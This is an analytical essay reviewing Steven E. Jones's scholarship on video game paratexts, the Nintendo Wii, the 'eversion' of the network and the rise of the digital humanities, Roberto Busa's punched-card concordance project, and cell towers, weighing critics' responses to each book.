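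Jones didn't think the habit of extending a story into the ordinary world was new. Dickens published *Our Mutual Friend* in monthly parts in 1864 and 1865, wrapped in advertisements, and sometimes adjusted his stories in response to readers' letters. In June 1865 his train ran off a viaduct at Staplehurst in Kent. After helping the injured for hours, he climbed back into the wreck for the manuscript of the next part. He told readers in a postscript that he had rescued two of his characters, "much soiled, but otherwise unhurt". In 2006 the makers of *Lost*, a television series about plane crash survivors, had a real publisher bring out a mystery novel by one of the fictional passengers. A character then found the manuscript on the beach. Both stunts were also publicity. Jones suggests that the Staplehurst crash helped to inspire *Lost*, but he offers only the resemblance as evidence.

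The science-fiction shooting game *Halo 2* (2004) was surrounded by even more elaborate material. To promote it, 4orty2wo Entertainment ran *I Love Bees*, an "alternate reality game" played partly in real-world locations. Players worked out map coordinates from online clues, went to public phones at those places, and took calls from actors. Some held up signs behind the podium during that year's presidential campaign. Roberts (2010) reports that the plot changed in response to what thousands of players did. Jones took this to show that *Halo* has no clear boundary, and that it exists in its novels, comics, interviews and online matches as well as on the disc.

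However, *Book Review* (2012), a blog post on Jones's book, points out that few *Halo* players bothered with *I Love Bees*. If most people played and enjoyed *Halo 2* without it, it can hardly be the essence of what the game meant to them. The case supports a more modest claim, that a game can mean different things to different players depending on how much of the surrounding material they take in.

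Jones's use of the word "paratext" is another difficulty. Švelch, in *Paratextuality in Game Studies* (2020), notes that Genette limited paratext to material for which the author or the author's associates take responsibility, and expected it to serve the main work. Jones ignored the first limit and rejected the second. *I Love Bees* was official publicity, so it falls within the first limit, but people also played it for its own sake. Švelch thinks that a term covering official trailers, fan discussions and whole separate games is too broad to be much use. Of the 235 academic texts on games that he checked, 70 percent nevertheless used the broad meaning, as Jones did, though it usually came from the game scholar Mia Consalvo, whose book *Cheating* had appeared a year before Jones's.

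Jones (2022), in *Response*, defended the broad meaning of "paratext". He used a book by Tolstoy to argue that Genette's definition had always been too rigid, even for print. He then used *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* and *Aglet*, a phone game for sneaker enthusiasts, to show that paratexts can lead people out of a game as well as into it. His criticism of Genette is fair, but a looser definition makes it harder to say what isn't paratext.

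Jones's chapter on *Katamari Damacy* is easier to defend because it starts from what the player does. A tiny prince rolls a sticky ball, picking up paper clips, then people, then vehicles, until his father, the King of All Cosmos, can turn the heap into a star. Jones reads this as a joke about collecting, and says that gaming is "always on some level about collecting", whether of points, objects or knowledge of the game's world. He draws on the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote about what collecting becomes when factories make identical objects. The chapter also discusses eBay and Japanese fan culture, and the blog reviewer found some of these connections arbitrary. But the central reading depends on the rolling ball, which every player has to use.

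### Who should study games

Jones's book came out during an argument about who should study games. In *Computer Game Studies, Year One*, the opening editorial of the journal *Game Studies*, Aarseth (2001) had called for an independent discipline. He wrote that games "can't be read as texts" because somebody has to play them, and that the result depends on the player's luck, skill and creativity. He complained of "colonising attempts" by scholars of film and literature. He accepted that English and other departments should also study games, but thought games too important to leave to them.

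Huntemann, who reviewed Jones's book for *Cinema Journal*, contrasted it with this program. She wrote that the book did not help to mark out a territory for game studies but did "quite the opposite", though she thought the exchange between disciplines was enriching the field. The blog reviewer said more bluntly that a committed "ludologist" (someone who studies games as systems of rules and play) would hate the book for treating game studies as textual studies "only not done as well". The reviewer called these complaints half-hearted and agreed that scholars shouldn't study games in isolation.

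Aarseth's point about play weakens Jones's approach less than it seems to, because by "text" Jones didn't mean a fixed set of words or a story. His chapter on *Façade*, in which the player visits a couple for drinks and types whatever they like, compares the game to a play that comes out differently at each performance. Textual scholars are used to works that exist in many versions. Aarseth's other argument, about institutions, is harder to answer. A new field needs its own jobs and methods, and a book that takes its methods from the study of printed books doesn't supply them, however good its readings are.

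The last chapter also raises the question of how much a critic has to play. Jones wrote about *Spore*, a game of evolving creatures, before its release, and relied on demonstrations, trailers and interviews. Roberts thought Jones came strikingly close to predicting the result, because players did put much of their effort into making creatures for one another's games, but the developers had already announced this feature. The blog reviewer objected that Jones was adding to the hype he was supposed to be analyzing. The trailers were the right evidence for a study of publicity, but not for judging whether the game was good to play.

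### The Wii and the living room

Jones had given one chapter to Nintendo's Wii console, which he compared to the illustrated gift books sold to young British women in the early nineteenth century. He returned to the console in *Codename Revolution* (2012), written with George Thiruvathukal, a computer scientist at Loyola. The book belongs to a series on platform studies, an approach that Bogost and Montfort introduced to study the hardware and basic software that a game's code runs on, and how the technical workings of a system affect what people create with it.

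Most consoles before the Wii used a controller with buttons and thumbsticks. The Wii, released in 2006, came with a wand-like remote that the player waves. *The Object of Platform Studies*, a conference paper Jones and Thiruvathukal gave before the book came out, explains that a chip inside the remote has microscopic moving parts that measure its motion along three axes in relation to gravity. The remote communicates with the console by infrared and Bluetooth, and the game turns the player's swing into the swing of a racket or a sword. Light guns for home consoles had used similar principles since the 1970s, and Nintendo's designers liked to find new uses for existing parts.

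Jones and Thiruvathukal argue that the remote moved the center of the game from the screen to the room. The MIT Press Podcast's *Codename Revolution* (2023) describes this as a turn from long, immersive games back to "family fun in the living room". People play with their whole bodies, and watch and laugh at one another as well as at the television. Jones and Thiruvathukal therefore call the Wii a "social platform", a phrase they tie to McKenzie and McGann. A console's hardware has a part in every stage of the social text, because developers make games for it, a company publishes them on it and players receive them through it.

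Their best example is *Red Steel*, a game of guns and swords that the French company Ubisoft released with the Wii in 2006. Critics were disappointed. Nintendo later sold an attachment with a gyroscope that let the console follow the player's arm more closely, and in 2010 Ubisoft released a sequel with completely new swordplay. The sequel shows designers responding to a chip, but Ubisoft also changed the software it built the game with and replaced the realistic graphics with a comic-book style, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the gyroscope.

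The harshest review came from TAG, a games research group whose book club Consalvo organized. The reviewer listed factual mistakes, including the claims that the disc slot glows blue whenever the console is on and that a processor with two 3.2-gigahertz cores runs at 6.4 gigahertz. Jones and Thiruvathukal also misread a designer who said that shooting games need an analog stick for precise control. They took "stick" to mean the Wii Remote and built an analysis on it, a more serious mistake because the book is about what that remote can do. The reviewer found plenty of technical detail in the middle chapters but no reason to care about it, and concluded that the book "fails at applying platform studies to any meaningful degree".

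That verdict is too sweeping, since the account of *Red Steel* does connect a component to a design. O'Donnell (2016) argues, more interestingly, in *Platforms in the Cloud* that attempts to open up a platform can leave it more opaque. He had spent three and a half years observing a studio that began making its Wii game on a development kit for the GameCube, Nintendo's previous console. The Wii in *Codename Revolution* seemed to him too finished and polished by comparison. Leorke, in *Rebranding the Platform*, directs some of his criticism at the whole series and asks whether its approach might hold back the wider study of platforms.

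The claim about the living room has a similar gap. Jones and Thiruvathukal relied heavily on published interviews with people at Nintendo and other game companies, and the TAG reviewer complained that they sometimes attributed intentions to Nintendo without a source. Interviews with designers are good evidence of what the company hoped families would do with the Wii, but somebody would have had to watch families play to find out what they did.

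## The network, punched cards and cell towers

Jones used the Wii again in *The Emergence of the Digital Humanities* (2014), this time as evidence of a change in how people pictured the internet. In the 1990s, he argued, most people imagined it as a separate place that they visited through a screen. Between about 2004 and 2008 they came to think of it as part of the ordinary world, something they carried in their pockets and used while walking around. In the same years the digital humanities acquired its name, a federal funding office and a good deal of publicity. Jones thought the field was both a response to this change and part of it.

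Jones calls this change "eversion", which means turning inside out. He took the word from the novelist William Gibson, who had also coined "cyberspace", in a 1982 story. Gibson got the idea for cyberspace from watching people lean into arcade games. He imagined that they longed to leave their bodies and disappear into a world behind the screen. In his novel *Spook Country* (2007), artists use GPS to attach three-dimensional images to real places, and the characters observe that cyberspace "is everting". One of them adds that there never was any cyberspace, only "a way we had of looking where we were headed".

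Jones's thesis allowed that people could still tell the digital from the physical. The sociologist Nathan Jurgenson had attacked "digital dualism", the belief that online and offline life are separate worlds. The writer Nicholas Carr had replied that people do feel a difference, and on Jones's reading he equated life offline with nature. Jones mostly sided with Jurgenson and objected to Carr's idealized nature, much as he had objected to the neo-Luddites'. But he agreed with Carr that critics should ask how people experience the difference. So his thesis is about perception, which is hard to date.

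### The dates

Jones's main evidence is a list of events that happened at about the same time. Facebook appeared in 2004, as did *A Companion to Digital Humanities*, the essay collection that did most to establish the field's name. In 2005 Google released the interface that lets other people's software use its maps, and Franco Moretti published *Graphs, Maps, Trees*, which promoted "distant reading", the study of patterns across large numbers of texts. Twitter and the Wii followed in 2006. The iPhone and the first issue of the journal *Digital Humanities Quarterly* came out in 2007. In 2008 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, set up its Office of Digital Humanities. Meanwhile Second Life, a virtual world that many people had taken for the future of the internet, "arguably peaked" and began to lose users and publicity.

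Some of these dates are imprecise, though that doesn't matter much if the change was gradual. Jones says Apple previewed the iPhone in 2006, but Steve Jobs first showed it in January 2007, and it went on sale that June. Jones includes the location app Foursquare and the 3D-printer company MakerBot, although by his own account both date from 2009. In *Spook Country* the change begins in May 2000, when the US government stopped reserving the more accurate GPS data for the military.

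The order of events is a bigger problem. The *Companion* came out before Google's map interface, Twitter, the Wii and the iPhone, so the field can't have got its name in response to them. In a later version of the argument, *The Emergence of the Digital Humanities (as the Network Is Everting)* (2016), Jones reports a more mundane reason for the name. The *Companion*'s title changed from "digitized" to "digital" humanities so that nobody would think the field was only about digitizing things. He thinks the new title also reflected the larger change, which he says was under way by about 2001. That may be so, but then the phones and consoles are evidence of a change that began before they came out.

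Jones also points out that the prefix "cyber" had begun to seem old-fashioned. He admits that governments still spoke of cyberattacks and cyberwarfare, and suggests that they were reluctant to face the fact that two worlds they had thought separate were merging. But the American security official he quotes called cyberspace the "endoskeleton of modern life", which is Jones's own idea in the old vocabulary, so the continued use of "cyber" is little evidence of whether governments were reluctant.

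### Lennon, Baker and Jones's reply

Brian Lennon, a literary scholar at Pennsylvania State University, wrote a scathing review. He thought a list of products was weak support for such a large claim, and that Jones was mostly arguing that "something is happening because we are talking about something happening". He also thought that no scholar is well placed to diagnose changes in a whole culture over ten years, and that Jones relied far too much on Gibson.

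Lennon is right that the coincidences prove little. Almost any academic field that grew between 2004 and 2008 would coincide with the iPhone equally well. Jones is more convincing when he shows how a technology entered the scholarship. Humanists used Google's interface to put historical data on maps. Bethany Nowviskie, who directed the Scholars' Lab at the University of Virginia, argued that Google's mass scanning of books had weakened scholars' influence over how digitization was done. Jones adds that some younger scholars had worked in technology companies and brought what they learned back to university research centers. These connections explain mapping and 3D printing fairly well. They explain distant reading, the computer analysis of large bodies of text, less well, because Jones himself describes it as an extension of the oldest work in humanities computing, the making of word indexes.

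Lennon also objected to what Jones had left out. The years in question included two wars and a financial crisis, and Lennon thought that talk of the digital humanities was partly a way to avoid talking about them. Jones had written that the people who make and discard the devices were not his topic and that he didn't mean to gloss over them, but Lennon replied that he had done so anyway.

Jones does mention exploited labor, environmental costs, surveillance, insecure academic jobs, and administrators who hope that the word "digital" will bring in money. But he mentions them only in passing and doesn't use them to explain why the field grew. The 2016 version names September 11 and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, though only as background to Gibson's plot. The omission weakens his argument because money is an obvious rival explanation for the field's growth. After 2008, a university short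 of funds had good reason to promote a branch of the humanities that could win grants, whatever anyone thought about cyberspace.

The historian James Baker (2014), in a review with the same title as the book, was much friendlier. He found Jones's explanation of the timing convincing but called the account "somewhat lopsided". Jones and most of the prominent North American scholars he discusses come from literature and new media, and Jones writes at length about fiction and video games. Baker wanted more about historians, geographers, musicologists and others, and about work in Europe, Australia, South America and India.

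In a published reply, Jones called Baker "quite right" about this and said that other scholars were already doing some of the wider mapping. He defended only the book's cheerful tone, pointing out that he had discussed the danger that the digital humanities might help universities to cut humanities funding or help governments with surveillance. The concession was gracious, but it also affects the thesis. If a change in how people saw the network produced the new field, then historians in Europe or India who had the same phones should have responded to it too, and Jones would have had to look at them to find out whether they did.

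### Aquinas on punched cards

Jones's next book, *Roberto Busa, S.J., and the Emergence of Humanities Computing* (2016), deals with an earlier beginning and covers money, politics and labor in much more depth. Busa (1913-2011) was an Italian Jesuit who wanted to use machines to make a concordance (an index of every word and where it occurs) to the works of Thomas Aquinas. He had already made one by hand for a single word, for his dissertation in 1946, according to *Jesuit who invented hypertext*, in the magazine *America*.

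In 1949 a wealthy Italian family paid for Busa to travel to North America on condition that he chaperone their fifteen-year-old son, as Fantoli (2023) recounts in a review of the book. The Library of Congress directed him to MIT, which directed him to IBM. In November he met IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson Sr., in New York. Busa liked to say he had won Watson over with a poster that read "The difficult we do right away; the impossible takes a little longer".

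Jones set out to "complicate the myth with history". In a 2015 conference paper, *Punched-Card Humanities*, he notes that IBM had founded its World Trade Corporation only months before the meeting. IBM was rebuilding its business in Europe, including Italy, and assigned Busa to the new subsidiary, where Paul Tasman worked with him for nearly thirty years. IBM also liked cultural projects because they made its machines seem more humane. Busa was evidently very persuasive, but the timing also helped him.

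A punched card is a stiff paper rectangle with patterns of holes that stand for letters and numbers. Operators typed Aquinas's Latin at keypunch machines, one phrase per card. Other machines then produced a separate card for each word, with a reference to its place in the text, and sorted the cards into alphabetical order. Scholars had to group the forms of a word under one dictionary heading, a step called lemmatization, because the machines couldn't identify "est" and "fuit" as forms of the same verb. Somebody had to carry the cards across the room between steps, the last of which was printing the lists by machine.

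In *The Priest and the Punched Cards*, an interview with his old university, Loyola University Chicago, Jones described this as "technically not yet computing". It was data processing, of the kind that businesses used for accounts and governments for censuses. Busa's operators had to set up each machine separately, sometimes by plugging wires into a board, whereas a modern computer stores its program and works through the steps by itself. More powerful machines existed. Busa would have walked past IBM's room-sized electronic calculator, on show at street level, on his way to see Watson, but he never used it for the concordance. John W. Ellison, a clergyman, was making a Bible concordance with a UNIVAC, a computer that used magnetic tape.

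Busa later blurred this distinction by sending cards from Italy to New York, where IBM transferred them to tape and processed them on one of its large computers. The distinction is still useful, because historians of computing tend to write about the famous giant machines, while ordinary users kept using older and cheaper equipment for years. IBM earned more from punched-card systems than from electronic computers until 1962.

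The choice of cards also affected what Busa could do with a text. In Washington he had seen a microfilm machine that attached labels to whole documents. He preferred cards because the results were easier to print, and cards let him break Aquinas into single words, rearrange them and search for patterns. Jones goes further in the conference paper and counts Busa's project among the ancestors of Watson, the IBM system that answers questions in ordinary language. He relies partly on Tasman, who said in 1968 that IBM's standard method of keyword indexing had grown out of Busa's experiments. Tasman was talking about the importance of his own work, though, and a keyword index is very different from Watson.

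### The factory in Gallarate

Busa founded a research center in 1956 in Gallarate, near Milan. In 1961 it moved into a former textile factory that a local family lent him rent-free, and it stayed there until 1967. IBM supplied the cards and, in effect, free use of the machines. The concordance, the *Index Thomisticus*, came out in 56 volumes in the 1970s.

Most of the operators were young women, many of them straight from the local Catholic school. They worked two four-hour shifts a day on two-year placements, took classes in English and theology, and left without a diploma. The scholars worked at a Jesuit college up the road. Jones found no evidence that any of the women moved into scholarly work.

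From 1957 Busa also worked on the Dead Sea Scrolls, ancient Jewish manuscripts discovered ten years earlier. He and Tasman adapted the cards and machines to read Hebrew from right to left. But it was hard to get transcripts and to find people who knew enough Hebrew to lemmatize them. In 1959 Busa had what he called a "nervous breakdown", and the index never appeared. Jones, who hadn't known about the project before he started his research, found the cards and tapes still in metal cabinets in Milan.

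Busa's center, the first for humanities computing, was doing government work within a few years of opening. At the height of the Cold War, he arranged for it to help with the machine translation of Russian, bringing together an IBM-sponsored group at Georgetown University, the US Atomic Energy Commission and Euratom, the European atomic agency, which had a site at nearby Ispra. His operators punched about a million words of Russian onto cards, and Euratom later hired some of them. Jones told Loyola that the center got some of its funding directly from this project. IBM was still by far the largest supporter, so Cold War money doesn't explain the center's existence.

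Stout (2019), in *Demythologizing the Priest and his Punched Cards*, noted that many recent criticisms of the digital humanities also apply to Busa's center. Corporate, government and scholarly interests mixed there, and the operators learned job skills while working on somebody else's research. Lennon had found this kind of detail lacking in Jones's earlier book. Jones never examined the years from 2004 to 2008 in this way, but he had now shown how he might have done so.

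### Rebuilding the center

Jones and colleagues in four countries then began to reconstruct the center digitally, with a federal grant that ran from 2017 to 2019. The project, RECAAL, takes its name from the center's Italian initials. Visitors to its website can explore a 3D model of the factory floor, rotate individual machines, read digitized documents and consult interviews with operators. Geoffrey Rockwell and Stéfan Sinclair worked out the steps from text to index. The project also has a version for the Oculus Rift, a virtual reality headset, although Jones had earlier treated virtual reality as an ideal of the 1990s.

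Jones calls the method reverse engineering, which means taking something apart to learn how it was put together, but much of the center is missing. The main hall had disappeared by 2012, and when Jones visited in March 2015 he found only an adjoining building, covered in scaffolding. The reconstructed workflow follows a plan from 1952, nine years before the move to the factory. Busa commissioned and captioned most of the photographs himself, and at least one looks staged. In many, the women bend over their keyboards while men in suits stand and watch. A model based on these sources could easily show the center as Busa wanted people to see it.

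Julianne Nyhan's work is the best corrective. She and Melissa Terras identified and interviewed former operators, and Jones drew on the transcripts while writing his book. Nyhan later recorded more interviews with Marco Passarotti for the reconstruction, and wrote a book about the operators, *Hidden and Devalued Feminized Labour in the Digital Humanities*.

Livia Canestraro, one of the first students and later the chief supervisor, told Nyhan and Terras that Busa had once tried to replace her with a young man. The students, including some of the men, rebelled, and she kept her post. She was grateful for an opportunity that few young women had at the time, but regretted never getting a "real diploma". She also showed Jones a snapshot of her own, in which pairs of women share a machine and two look straight at the camera. Jones thinks it suggests a more collaborative place than the official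 pictures do.

Memories recorded half a century later can be unreliable, and people who agree to be interviewed may not be typical. But Jones's other main sources came from Busa and IBM, and neither had much reason to preserve a story about a rebellion.

Fantoli instead connected Jones's close attention to machines in the book with the "computational humanities", a movement that started in 2019 among researchers who wanted more room for advanced computing than the digital humanities gave them. She thought Jones had anticipated their wish to put computing back at the center, although he had spent years arguing that the digital humanities should make room for video games.

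### Towers

If the network is part of the physical world, people have to build it. In *Cell Tower* (2020), Jones asks why people want their connections to be invisible and everywhere, when providing them takes so much steel, cement and cable.

One of his examples is a cell tower built as a white cross, about 150 feet tall, beside Interstate 75 in Tampa, on the grounds of the New Life Tabernacle Church. In *What's Inside That Giant Cross?*, an excerpt printed in *The Paris Review*, Jones describes being let inside the security fence by a technician and seeing a rack of eight batteries, a generator and a fresh concrete slab for a second phone company. The pastor thought Verizon's offer was providential, because a church has to reach people. Some local residents phoned to complain that the money should have gone to feed the hungry. The cross is a good example for Jones because it stands in plain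 view of drivers who don't recognize it as a cell tower.

In August 2022 he returned to the subject in an essay for *The Conversation*, *Cell towers have come to symbolize our deep collective anxieties*. He began with *Fall*, a film about two climbers stranded on a 2,000-foot television tower, too high to get a phone signal. In another film, *Cell*, a signal from a tower turns people into zombies. Jones thinks towers are frightening because they are the visible part of an otherwise invisible network that people depend on. Some people deal with this by not noticing the towers, and phone companies help them by disguising some as pine or palm trees, though the disguises are usually poor. Others become paranoid. 5G networks need many more antennas, placed closer together, and some people wrongly blamed them for cancer or COVID-19. In 2020 there was a spate of arson attacks on towers.

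The arson reminded Jones of the Luddites, whom he described as workers who sabotaged "new mechanical looms that were putting them out of work". The comparison is looser than he would once have allowed. The stocking frames and cloth-finishing machines that *Against Technology* discusses at length weren't looms. The Luddites also attacked machines that really did threaten their living, while an arsonist who thought that 5G caused COVID-19 was wrong about what the machine did.

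Jones suggests that some of the extreme reactions to cell towers may be displaced anxiety about real dangers, because the networks behind the towers belong to powerful companies and governments and are gradually eroding people's privacy. This plausibly explains why the films work. But the conspiracy theories behind the fires were mostly about illness, and Jones gives no evidence that the people who set the fires were worried about privacy.
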